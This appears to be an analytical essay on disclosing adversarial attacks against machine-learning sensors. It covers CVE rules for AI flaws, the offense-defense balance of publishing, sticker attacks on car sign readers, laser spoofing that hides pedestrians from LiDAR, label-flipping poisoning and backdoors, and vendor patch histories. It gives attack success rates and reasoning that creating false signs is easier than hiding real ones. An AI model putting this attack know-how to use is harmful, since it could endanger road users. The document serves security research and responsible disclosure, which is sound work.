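I don't think the March 2020 note gives a maker public notice of every attack that fools its sensor with an altered input. The note itself includes a good counterexample, a 2019 demonstration on a closed course in which stickers on the road surface made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes. Nobody could have deduced that from a general statement about gradient descent. Tesla's engineers might have suspected that some input would mislead the car, but they would still have had to find out which one, and whether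 the rest of the car's software would act on the mistake.

CERT/CC acknowledges that the amount of access an attacker needs isn't always clear, and that known attacks took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. Makers also tend not to reveal which algorithms they use, so even a customer who has read CERT/CC's note may not know whether it applies.

For the roadside microphone, the missing facts would include whether a driver could play the altered sound from a moving truck, how loud it would have to be, and whether a second sensor would detect the error. A researcher who has tested these things knows something the maker may not. A warning that applies to every classifier also gives a maker little reason to examine any particular one.

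### Who would own the flaw

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), which shares three of the note's four authors, examines what would happen if flaws like this one received catalogue numbers. The main catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The paper explains that when US government rules tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which requires a CVE number for every entry. An attack can therefore be famous among researchers and still not be "known" in the sense that determines what maintenance staff do.

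They first considered giving the number to the algorithm. Under the rules at the time, a flaw in a shared method got a single number if there was no secure way to use the method. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so one number would have covered every affected product. By contrast, programmers can handle rounding errors safely, so each program that doesn't gets its own number.

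MD5, an old method for computing hashes, has a CVE number for its weakness and a standards body that published its specification. Gradient descent has no owner or standards body, so Spring and colleagues considered treating the researchers who published the method as its vendor, but thought them poorly suited to maintaining it.

Severity was also hard to score. The usual scoring system uses the reasonable worst case, and a single number would have to cover both a photo-sorting program and a car that might crash. Spring and colleagues scored the flaw 10.0, the maximum, but its score on CERT/CC's own page is 0. They suspected that the scoring system was at fault.

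The paper concluded that the rules favoured assigning the flaw a number, but several of CERT/CC's analysts disagreed. Many organisations require staff to fix numbered flaws promptly, and nobody could fix this one, so these analysts preferred to list it as a general type of weakness. The paper makes no final recommendation.

The other option was to number individual trained models. The example was a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid the wearer from two widely used person-detection programs. A number for each pairing of model and attack would allow more useful advice. For instance, a site could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed shirt. But people copy and modify published models, so tracking every affected version would be a lot of work. Every released model would also have at least one open entry, which might discourage researchers from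 sharing models.

A flaw in a finished product is easier to handle. Spring and colleagues mention a CVE entry for a flaw in Apple's Face ID, which Apple fixed by improving its machine learning models. Apple released no details, so the entry may not concern the kind of attack discussed here. But it shows that a flaw in a learned component can have a CVE number, a responsible owner and a fix.

The people a researcher could warn are also the people who could take responsibility for the measured result. A researcher has nobody to notify about gradient descent. Whoever published a model can post a warning but can't recall the copies. The maker of a roadside system can tell its customers, even if it can't repair the sensor.

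Spring and colleagues also observed that researchers who attack trained models work under a "zero notification paradigm", publishing without warning those who develop or use the algorithm. They expected this practice to conflict with coordinated disclosure as soon as such an attack received a vulnerability number and affected a widely used product.

### What the catalogues list in 2026

The current rules deal with some of the analysts' objections. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August, the organisations that assign numbers may not base a decision solely on the product's use of machine learning. They should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, and lean towards assigning one when the decision is unclear. But each entry must name at least one product that is or may be affected, and the product should have been publicly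 available at some point. Gradient descent would still fit these rules poorly, but an old attack that works on a named microphone could qualify.

Dahme's result could not receive a number, because the poisoned model was never a public product and the rules forbid numbers for flaws that somebody built deliberately for research.

The rules could also cover the last row of the table. A change over time can count as a new vulnerability, and one of the examples is faster computers making an old cryptographic method insecure. A sharp fall in the estimated number of poisoned documents an attack needs seems comparable, although the attack always needed that few and nobody had measured it.

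The rules fit attacks on the sensor itself less well. They advise against assigning numbers to physical attacks unless the product has a feature, supported claim or policy meant to defend against them. Their examples concern theft, damage and access to internal parts, so it isn't obvious whether a laser aimed at a microphone from across the street would count as a physical attack. If it does, a microphone that is easy to fool with a laser could have no catalogue entry because its maker never promised resistance to lasers. The rules also exclude brute-force radio jamming.

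Disagreement about models continues. The CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" from its AI working group's survey on assigning numbers. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), by October that year the group had drafted guidance for companies that release AI products, and emphasised that most problems arise in the applications that use models, not in the models.

*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from the AI chip and software maker NVIDIA, argues for this position at more length. NVIDIA would ask whether a flaw is unique to one model, in which case a CVE number would help users find and fix it. It thinks flaws almost never are, so a number would usually only restate that models are open to known families of attack. It compares a model to a database that answers a malicious query correctly, where the fault lies in the application that passed the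 query on without checking it.

The comparison is less persuasive for sensors. Programmers know how to make database queries safe, but CERT/CC warned that cleaning up a classifier's input doesn't stop an informed attacker. A roadside system also can't easily reject input from a suspicious truck. It can also be hard to tell whether anything is wrong, because a classifier may sometimes mistake trucks for cars even without an attack. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, notes that models have no distinct exploited and unexploited states.

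NVIDIA allows one exception, for deliberate poisoning that plants a reproducible backdoor in a particular model file. Users can check whether they have that file and delete it. By this standard, a poisoned copy of a vehicle classifier that people had downloaded might qualify for a number, but the general fact that label flipping works on vehicle sounds would not.

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, publishes a separate catalogue for general types of weakness, the Common Weakness Enumeration. In 2020 it had one entry for attacks on machine learning, and Spring and colleagues counted at least ten more kinds of failure that it might add, including poisoning and backdoors. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a list from April 2026, has four entries specific to AI. One covers altered images and sounds, the other three concern generative AI, and none covers poisoned training data.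 MITRE says it is still difficult to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. In October, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), the catalogue gained 16 entries across all subjects and a way to record the stage of AI development at which a weakness arises.

A specialised database hasn't filled the gap. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerabilities in the AI Vulnerability Database, all entered in 2022 and 2023. A CVE number also means less than it did. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that the US agency NIST would stop automatically adding severity scores and product data to many entries in the national database.

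An author who finds no entry for a sensor attack in these catalogues learns very little about whether the maker knows of it. Finding a general entry isn't much better, since it doesn't show that anyone has checked the product.

### Two readings of the acoustic study

Dahme's disclosure statement treats the attack in *Poisoned Acoustics* as known. Elsewhere in the paper, Dahme calls the collapse of the backdoor trigger a "novel" effect and claims to prove that overall accuracy can't reveal an attack on a rare class. Dahme extends both claims to four other kinds of sensor.

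The study could be called new because these claims amount to advice that even a reader who had never thought about radio receivers could use to plan an attack. Dahme writes that the collapse "simplifies the adversary's task", because an attacker can leave the spectrograms alone and change only the labels. An attacker could use the proof to choose which class to attack, and the section on other sensors lists likely targets, such as cyclists in LiDAR data and small drones in radar data. Dahme also states there that most benchmarks for radio sensing rely mainly on overall accuracy, which suggests where an attack might go unnoticed.

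On the other reading, attackers could already have worked out most of this. Label flipping aimed at one class was already in the literature, and anyone who understands averages can see that a small class hardly affects them. The collapse was a backdoor failing, so it gives an attacker no new ability.

The extension to other sensors is weaker than it sounds, because a rare class can still have many examples. Dahme needed only 48 flips to mislabel about a quarter of the training trucks. If a LiDAR dataset contained 10,000 cyclists, an attacker would need about 2,600 flips to mislabel the same share, and would have to get all of them past whoever checks the labels. Dahme doesn't test whether a smaller share would work.

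The second reading seems better to me. The study applies a known attack to a new kind of sensor and gives a rough figure for the dose, so it belongs in the third row of the table. But Dahme invites the first reading by claiming novelty in the abstract and disclaiming it in the disclosure statement. The two statements are compatible if the explanation is new and the technique is old, and Dahme could have said so. If Dahme had run the LiDAR attack on the training data of a named product, the study would have moved to the fourth row, and Dahme should have told the developer before publishing.

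### Asking what a reader could newly do

An author could state what a capable reader could do after reading the paper that they couldn't do before, which would be more specific than declaring the attack known or new. A capable reader means someone who knows the published literature, owns the usual equipment and can use current AI tools.

Readers of Dahme gained little. They could already flip labels, and now have some reason to expect the attack to work on a small sound classifier. Readers of the 250-document study gained more, because they could plan a much smaller attack on a large model. Readers of Kortz and colleagues' paper gained a new way to deceive Wi-Fi sensing.

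Authors may still judge their own work too favorably, so it would help to have a colleague from outside the project check it. The colleague first reads only the earlier literature and writes down how they would attack the system, including the target, the equipment and the number of attempts they expect to need. They then read the draft and revise the plan. The changes are what the paper adds for an attacker. If the changes concern a named product, its maker should hear about them before publication. If they would help against many products, the author should consider withholding some details.

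This check could take an afternoon, and a reviewer could ask to see both plans. It would miss anything the colleague didn't think of, and two colleagues might well disagree. A language model could quickly generate extra plans, provided it hadn't had access to a preprint of the paper.

As AI tools improve, capable readers will be able to work out more from old papers alone, so fewer new mechanisms will add to what they could find themselves. Measurements on a particular product will probably keep their value longer, because a reader still needs the product to make them.

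## Whether published measurements help attackers or defenders more

A list of what a paper newly enables attackers to do leaves out what makers and operators gain from reading it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for comparing the two sides' gains. The paper is more about people who misuse AI, for instance to fake a chief executive's voice on the phone, than about people who deceive AI systems. But it also applies the framework to locks, viruses and nuclear engineering, and the framework suits sensors fairly well.

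### What each side knows, can use and can fix

Suppose a researcher tests 30 published ways of disguising a truck's sound on a commercial roadside classifier, and one works.

Publishing this result does little to help attackers who would have learned it anyway, by working it out or from one another. The 30 methods are public, so an attacker could repeat the test. But a driver who passes the microphone doesn't see how the system classified the truck, so can't easily tell which disguise worked. The researcher's paper would provide that information.

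Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes the most difference to people who can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. They call this skill range the "Goldilocks zone", and it varies with what researchers release. The idea behind an attack mostly helps skilled people, while code mostly helps the less skilled, since experts could write their own. In the truck example, an acoustics engineer might learn something from a description of the disguise, but any driver with a loudspeaker could play a working recording. The researcher could therefore publish the success rate and withhold the recording.

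Defenders may also know the result already or be unable to use it, and they need a remedy they can get to everyone affected. Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosure often favours the defenders of software, because patches are usually quick to write and install. Their contrasting example is a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only simple, fully effective remedy was to give up master keys, and somebody would have had to change the locks by hand. Roadside microphones are more like locks than software, though a road authority may have a cheaper option than replacing them, such as a weighbridge.

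A simple calculation brings these factors together. Suppose attackers would succeed r times a month for T months, until somebody fixed the problem. Publication changes the rate to r′ and the time to T′. It reduces the number of successful attacks only if

r′ × T′ < r × T

Without publication, one overloaded truck a month might get past the microphone for two years, for a total of 24. Publication might raise the rate to three a month but lead the road authority to install a weighbridge after six months, for a total of 18. If the authority took a year, the total would be 36. If nobody would have used the attack without publication, publishing it could only increase the number.

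Shevlane and Dafoe also say researchers should disregard the common argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Many small additions could together give attackers a useful guide, even if no single paper mattered much.

This rule makes little difference to studies like Dahme's, in which researchers attack only their own models. It matters more for products, because if everyone published which old attacks worked on which cars without warning the makers, attackers could look up which attack to use on each car. The rule seems too strict about methods that have been public for years, since no researcher can withdraw those.

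### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues came close to compiling part of such a catalogue. Many cars use a camera to recognise traffic signs and show them to the driver. Earlier researchers had designed stickers that, when placed on a sign, stop the software from detecting it, but had tested them almost entirely on academic models. It was therefore unclear how well the stickers would work on the cars people drive.

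The team chose three published attacks that had fooled models other than the ones they were designed on. That ability matters because an attacker can't see inside a carmaker's model, and has to design the sticker on a public model and hope it also works on the car. None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks by reading the papers and consulting the inventors. The rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time on the original models, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Withholding the code evidently didn't stop skilled researchers from rebuilding the attacks, though an attacker would probably get less help from the inventors.

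The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs (one did both), which gave five functions to attack. The team tried the three attacks on each function, designing each attack on two public models, for a total of 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the empty roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

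| Function | Car remembers signs | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, a rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. The published rates were also poor predictors of which attack would work. The attack with the highest original rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, fooled Car 2.

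The average of 6.67% is easy to misread because none of the functions failed at that rate. Each combination worked on either all three drives or none. An attacker who knew which sticker would hide a stop sign from Car 2 would care about its three successes out of three, not the average.

Three drives are too few to show that a sticker always works. Wang and colleagues write that they couldn't calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its results didn't vary, but a standard 95% confidence interval can still be calculated. The interval for the success rate is about 29% to 100% when all three drives succeed, and 0% to about 71% when all three fail. The researchers explain that 30 drives for each sign would have taken at least ten hours per car, during which the sunlight would have changed. Their conclusion that the attacks don't generalise is better supported, because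 it draws on 84 failed drives across all four cars.

### How a car's memory changes the odds

The team noticed that some cars kept responding to signs that were no longer in view. To test this, they parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object-tracking software typically keeps objects in memory for less than three seconds.

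This memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack must work at every moment when the car could detect and memorise it. It makes it easier to create a false sign, because the car needs to be fooled only once. If p is the chance of success at each of m moments, and the moments are independent, then:

chance of hiding a real sign = pᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Suppose the system looks for a sign at six moments. An attack that hides a real sign must work at all six, so if it works 90% of the time at each moment, it succeeds overall with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. An attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once, so if it works 30% of the time at each moment, it succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. The second attack is therefore more likely to succeed on the road, even though its success rate in a test of single moments is a third of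 the first attack's.

The moments probably aren't independent, since the camera records the same sticker in much the same light throughout. If success at one moment guaranteed success at all the others, the chances would stay at 90% and 30%. The real figures are presumably between these and the figures for independent moments.

When Wang and colleagues applied similar formulas to tests of the hiding attacks on academic models, the average success rate on unfamiliar models fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. One earlier paper had proposed both kinds of attack, and its hiding attack had looked stronger. The formulas reversed that ranking, with estimated success rates on unfamiliar models of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for creating a false one. The team didn't try to create false signs for the four cars, so the reassuring 6.67% doesn't cover the attack that their analysis suggests is easier.

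Memory also can't explain all the failures. Car 1 had no memory, which should have made it easier to fool, yet all six combinations failed on it. Both successes were against Car 2, which had a memory. The team calls memory one potential major factor and says the carmakers' secrecy about their software limits how much more they can explain.

The low test speed may also have made hiding a sign look harder than it would be in traffic. Suppose a car can read a sign from 30 metres away and needs one second to memorise it. At 5 mph the car has about 13 chances to do so, and an attack that works 90% of the time on each chance would hide the sign only 25% of the time. At 30 mph the car has about two chances, and the same attack would succeed 81% of the time. A carmaker should therefore be cautious about treating the 28 failures as proof of safety.

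The study gives carmakers specific goals. A car can defeat a hiding attack by detecting the sign once, but it must reject false signs every time. Attackers can learn from the same formulas, without any code, that a false sign needs to fool the car only once. Wang and colleagues told the makers of all four cars about the results and agreed with them not to identify the cars exactly. Instead, they named five models, of which they had tested four. An owner of Car 2 therefore can't learn from the paper that the car is vulnerable, which seems acceptable if the maker is working on the problem.

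### Hiding a pedestrian from a LiDAR at 60 km/h

More realistic tests can also make an attack look more dangerous. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* at the same 2025 conference as the traffic sign study. Earlier researchers had fooled LiDARs with lasers only from 15 metres or less and on vehicles moving at 5 km/h or less, so it was reasonable to doubt that anyone could keep a laser on a small sensor on the roof of a fast car.

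Sato and colleagues built a device that uses an infrared camera to find a LiDAR by its laser light and a motor to turn the attacking lasers towards it from up to 110 metres away. For the main test, they combined this new aiming equipment with an attack they had already published, which fires pulses so rapidly that the LiDAR loses the reflections from real objects.

On a private road, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The researchers ran the LiDAR maker's own detection software on the readings. With the car travelling at 60 km/h, the laser attack hid the pedestrian 100% of the time at 30 to 70 metres, 96% of the time at 20 to 30 metres, and 85% of the time at less than 20 metres. A car needs about 20 metres to brake from that speed, not counting reaction time. Without the attack, the software always detected the pedestrian at 20 to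 40 metres, so the lasers caused the failures in that range.

The team made only four drives at each speed, so 96% must be a share of individual LiDAR readings, not of drives. As with the signs, the figure isn't the chance of a crash. If the car braked after a single detection and had ten independent chances to detect the pedestrian, the attack would succeed all ten times in only 66% of cases. Software that waited for several detections before braking would be easier to fool.

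They also invented a version of the attack for newer LiDARs that recognise their own pulses by the time between them. It fires only while the LiDAR is scanning the area the attacker wants to hide, so the laser can cool between bursts and pulse faster. At 60 km/h it hid the pedestrian every time at 50 to 70 metres, where the software always detected the pedestrian without an attack. At 20 to 30 metres the reported success rate was 50%, but the software detected the pedestrian in only 49% of readings there even without an attack. If success means only that the software missed the pedestrian, the attack had no visible effect at that distance.

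No self-driving software controlled the car in these fast tests. In a separate test at 5 km/h, the open-source driving system Autoware.ai stopped a vehicle seven metres before an inflatable car when there was no attack, but crashed into it during an attack. The researchers say their test site didn't allow high-speed automated driving. They think the crash would very likely happen at higher speeds too, which is plausible but depends on whether a vehicle's cameras or radar would detect the obstacle.

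Sato and colleagues informed companies that use LiDAR for automated driving before they published, then put videos and detailed descriptions of the hardware online. The device is expensive and takes expertise to build, so these materials mainly help people who have money and some skill in optics but couldn't have designed it themselves. Defenders also learned that the attack leaves an unusual random pattern in the readings. Software should be able to recognise this pattern, and the vehicle could slow down when it appears. This makes the case for publication much stronger than it would be if the only remedy were to replace every LiDAR.

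Nobody could have predicted from the earlier papers that most of the stickers would fail on real cars while the lasers would work at speed. But defenders rarely see failed attacks. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Ethical Testing in the Real World* that researchers may be unable to publish an unsuccessful attack. Of the seven papers they examined on hats, clothes and glasses meant to defeat cameras, six had a known number of test subjects, ranging from one to ten. If failures go unpublished and successes come from such small tests, the literature probably makes attacks look more reliable than they are.

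### What attackers have been seen to do

How much a paper helps attackers also depends on whether they use research. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for signs that criminals used the kind of attack academics study, in which a computer calculates small changes to an input that will mislead a model. They searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The search was crude, and victims can't report attacks they never notice.

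Apruzzese and colleagues also examined fake login pages that criminals had built to steal passwords. A security company's detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The criminals had mostly used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo or changing how its name looked. The researchers concluded that attackers prefer methods that work with little effort, though they acknowledge that they couldn't be certain how any particular page was made.

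A more serious weakness is that the sample contained only pages that left the detector unsure. It would have missed the most successful attacks, which make the detector confident that a fake page is safe. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

More recent evidence from computer networks also suggests that attackers rely on old methods. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, but AI had made them faster and more persistent while lowering their costs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, they exploited weaknesses such as leaked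 or default passwords and badly configured systems. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA reached a similar view, finding that the tools let attackers target more organisations and try a greater variety of routes without changing their techniques.

This may not last, because better models may make sophisticated attacks as easy to carry out as simple ones. In December the NCSC published a post called *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

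If attackers mostly ignore research, publishing a complicated new attack may do less harm than people fear. Publishing measurements of known attacks may be riskier, because attackers seem to use old, cheap methods. A paper that identifies which ordinary sticker works on which car may help a criminal more than one describing a new attack that takes months to reproduce.

AI also changes who benefits most from publication. Publication now helps some people more, because a model can turn a technical paper they couldn't have followed into working code. It helps some experts less, because they can now use AI to find the result themselves. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Richard Horne, the agency's head, blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for far too long and that attackers can now find on a huge scale. A sensor's owner may likewise have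 tolerated a known weakness because few people had the skill to exploit it.

These findings concern websites and computer networks, where an attacker can make thousands of attempts from a desk. Someone attacking a traffic camera has to go to the site with a sticker or a laser, and might get caught. That should make attacks on sensors rarer, but an attacker with a strong motive, such as a haulage firm that regularly overloads its trucks, may need only one method that works.

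### What authors write about their own work

Authors might be well placed to judge whom their work helps. In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) examined the 88 statements in papers on attacking and defending machine-learning models.

Only 45 of the 88 mentioned any negative effect, and 23 mentioned a harm to security, most often that somebody might misuse a published attack. Five discussed the ethics of carrying out the research. Fifty-eight mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work. These figures suggest that a statement of benefits is weak evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders. Leaving out negative effects wasn't necessarily careless, since many of the papers proposed defences and the requirement was new. Dahme's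 disclosure statement also lists benefits and reasons to expect little harm, but no way the paper might help an attacker.

The study also found that 62 of the statements treated making models harder to fool as good in itself. *Adversarial for Good?* objects that this depends on what the model is for. If a government uses face recognition to track protesters, the person trying to fool the system may be the one who deserves help. In such cases, the labels "attacker" and "defender" are poor guides to who should benefit from publication. This is hardly a problem for a system that guards a weak bridge, although a camera that recognises trucks may also record where their drivers go.

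Exaggerated success rates can harm people who rely on these techniques for protection. Albert and colleagues report that advocates had approached several of them about using the techniques in high-risk situations. A protester who trusts a hat that researchers have tested on one person could face arrest if it fails. An honest measurement of how often it fails would help that protester, but the camera's operator could also use it to learn how well the system works.

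### Data that would settle the question

The most useful data would be counts of real attacks before and after a publication. LiDAR is a promising place to start, because the pattern that Sato and colleagues describe should be visible in stored readings. Companies with fleets of automated vehicles could search recordings from before and after the paper came out and count how often the pattern appeared each month, to see whether it became more common.

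A rise after publication might still have another cause, such as more vehicles on the road or more attackers. To allow for this, the companies could measure how often the pattern appears per million kilometres and compare that with the rate of another form of interference that no recent paper had described. If only the published attack became more common, the paper would be a likely cause. If neither became more common, that would be some evidence that the publication had done little harm, provided the fleets had driven far enough to encounter a rare attack.

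For the roadside microphone, a road authority could put weighbridges at a few sites and compare their records with the classifier's to find how many heavy trucks were counted as cars. The classifier also makes ordinary mistakes, so the authority would have to run the comparison for some time before any publication to measure how often they occur.

Researchers could help by reporting failed attempts and the resources each attack required, including people's time. A 2021 contest to fool phishing detectors illustrates why time should be included. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning two-person team needed only 320 queries to the detectors but took 42 days, partly because they waited to see how their rivals did. A person working alone needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. A criminal in a hurry would probably have preferred the second attack, even though it needed more queries.

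Even a perfect count of attacks would give only the rates r and r′. Working out whether publication reduced the total number of attacks also requires T and T′, the times makers and operators take to fix the problem with and without publication.

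## Whether telling the maker leads to a fix

The maker has to produce a fix and operators then have to install it, and both steps take time. In one well-documented case, a maker of traffic sensors released an update 400 days after a researcher first reported flaws in them, and some cities may not have installed it.

### A traffic sensor, 2013 to 2015

Sensys Networks, of Berkeley, California, makes wireless vehicle detectors that sit in the road surface. Each detector radios its readings to a nearby access point, and a traffic controller can use the readings to time the lights. Cesar Cerrudo, chief technology officer of the security firm IOActive Labs, found that the detectors sent their readings unencrypted and accepted new software without properly checking it. An attacker could send false readings or disable a detector. Both weaknesses were of known types, but many cities had bought the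 detectors.

Cerrudo writes in IOActive's *Hacking US (and UK, Australia, France, etc.) Traffic Control Systems* (2014) that the first report went to ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, on 31 July 2013, and that ICS-CERT contacted Sensys that September. Sensys replied that the flaws weren't important, that customers had wanted the devices to work this way, and that the detectors didn't control traffic lights directly. It had already fixed one flaw in newer versions, but cities would have to replace their old devices to get the fix. According to SecurityWeek's *Security Researcher Explains Ease of Hacking Traffic Control Systems*, Sensys told Cerrudo there was "nothing broken on the system", because it had never meant to protect the radio data.

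Cerrudo went public on 30 April 2014 in a post that gave no technical details and didn't name the maker, but confirmed to SecurityWeek that it was Sensys. By then Cerrudo had listened to detectors in Seattle, New York and Washington to check that real installations had the same weaknesses. In late July, in IOActive's *Hacking Washington DC traffic control systems* (2014), Cerrudo was still complaining about Sensys's lack of cooperation. Cerrudo then gave a talk at the DEF CON hacking conference on 8 August. In its abstract, *Hacking US (and UK & Australia & France etc.) traffic control systems*, Cerrudo promised that anyone would be able to attack the devices afterwards, since there was no patch.

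The updates arrived in early September. ICS-CERT's *Sensys Networks Traffic Sensor Vulnerabilities (Update A)* (2014) revises an advisory of 4 September and lists CVE-2014-2378 for the unchecked software and CVE-2014-2379 for the unencrypted data. According to SecurityWeek's *Vendor Fixes Vulnerabilities in Wireless Traffic Sensors*, Sensys denied that Cerrudo had hacked its systems and called the updates "anti-vandalism enhancements". The free updates added encryption and authentication, and they reached existing detectors by radio, so cities didn't have to dig up their roads.

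Sensys may have had some reason not to hurry. ICS-CERT thought an attack would take a high level of skill and have a limited effect, and that traffic lights linked to a disabled detector might switch to fixed timings. Cerrudo, however, thought anyone with $100 of hardware could cause traffic jams and perhaps deadly accidents.

### Did publicity cause the update?

Sensys resisted during nine months of private contact, then released an update 127 days after Cerrudo's post and 27 days after the DEF CON talk. This order of events suggests that publicity caused the update but doesn't prove it. Adding encryption to devices already in the road probably takes longer than 27 days, so Sensys had probably started work on the update before the talk.

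ICS-CERT may have started preparing an advisory before Cerrudo's post. OpenCVE's *CVE-2014-2379* (2014) shows that someone reserved the number for the encryption flaw on 13 March, almost seven weeks earlier. This is weak evidence, because organisations can reserve numbers in blocks before they know what they will use them for.

Sensys's internal records would show when the work began. The filing date of a patent on encryption and authentication for wireless sensors might be a public clue. Sensys Networks (2017) later announced the patent's approval. For now, the case supports only the narrower conclusion that private notice alone didn't produce a fix within nine months.

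It is also unclear how many cities benefited. Chemical Facility Security News' *ICS-CERT Publishes Traffic Light Sensor Advisory* (2014) reported no sign that Cerrudo had been able to check the fix, and ITS International's *Sensys Networks enhances wireless networks anti-vandalism features* (2014) described the new features as optional. In April 2015 Cerrudo tested detectors in San Francisco again and found them still unencrypted, according to StateScoop's *How smart cities could be vulnerable to hackers*.

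The city may not have installed the update or switched on the new features. Cerrudo (2015), in *An Emerging US (and World) Threat*, writes that cities often leave available encryption off because installers lack security knowledge or find it too complicated. But ICS-CERT says the update encrypts software downloads and authenticates sensor data. With authentication, an access point can reject false readings even if anyone nearby can read the real ones, so unencrypted readings alone don't prove that San Francisco's detectors were still open to attack.

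### Black tape on a speed limit sign

The makers were much friendlier in a case involving a trained model, but they didn't fix the existing product. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, describes 18 months of work that began with reproducing published sticker attacks on traffic sign classifiers. The researchers then tried their stickers on two 2016 Teslas, whose Mobileye camera system reads speed limits.

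The stickers worked almost immediately, so the researchers used fewer and fewer to find out when the attack would fail. They got down to a single strip of black tape, about two inches long, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign and made the camera read the sign as 85. Many people who saw the sign didn't notice the change.

McAfee told Tesla about the attack on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, and published on 19 February 2020, well after its 90-day minimum. Both companies were grateful and interested, but neither announced a plan to fix the existing system. Mobileye said newer versions of its camera could handle altered signs. Those versions didn't help owners of older cars, though publication gave them a reason to distrust the displayed speed limit.

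Sensys argued with the researcher but then updated devices already in the road. Tesla and Mobileye thanked the researchers but left the old cameras unchanged. A researcher therefore shouldn't take a polite reply as a sign that a fix is coming, and should ask which versions the maker will fix and how owners will get the update.

### Why a learned weakness is hard to patch

Sensys could add encryption because engineers know how to protect a radio message. They have no equally dependable remedy for a model that misreads an altered sign. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a competition to make an image classifier harder to fool. The winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. Attacks still worked on it more than half the time.

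An operator might reasonably refuse such a patch. On ordinary traffic, a roadside classifier with those accuracy figures would make 380 mistakes per 1,000 vehicles instead of 210. If every attack worked without the patch and half worked with it, the patch would be worthwhile only if more than a quarter of vehicles carried an attack, assuming all mistakes were equally harmful. If missing an overloaded truck were instead 50 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the threshold would fall to about 0.7%. The operator of a weak bridge might therefore want a patch that a traffic survey team would reject.

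Retraining can also be expensive. Lohn and Hoffman report that OpenAI found a bug affecting its GPT-3 language model but decided it wasn't serious enough to justify retraining, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Cost is a much smaller obstacle for many sensors. Dahme's compact sound classifier was trained on about 6,700 clips, and retraining it should cost very little. Collecting new recordings, testing the new model and installing it on every device would probably cost more.

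A defence against one attack can also make a different attack easier. In Lohn and Hoffman's example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image may make it easier for them to make a nonexistent tank appear. The memory for traffic signs that Wang and colleagues found in cars involves a similar trade-off.

Makers also need to know which other models have the weakness. One of the speed limit signs McAfee altered fooled three well-known public image classifiers as well as the one in McAfee's laboratory, but most of the stickers Wang and colleagues tested against commercial cars failed. Lohn and Hoffman write that models adapted to individual users may each have their own flaws, even if they share a base model. A maker that sells several versions of a classifier therefore has to test both the attack and the repair on each one.

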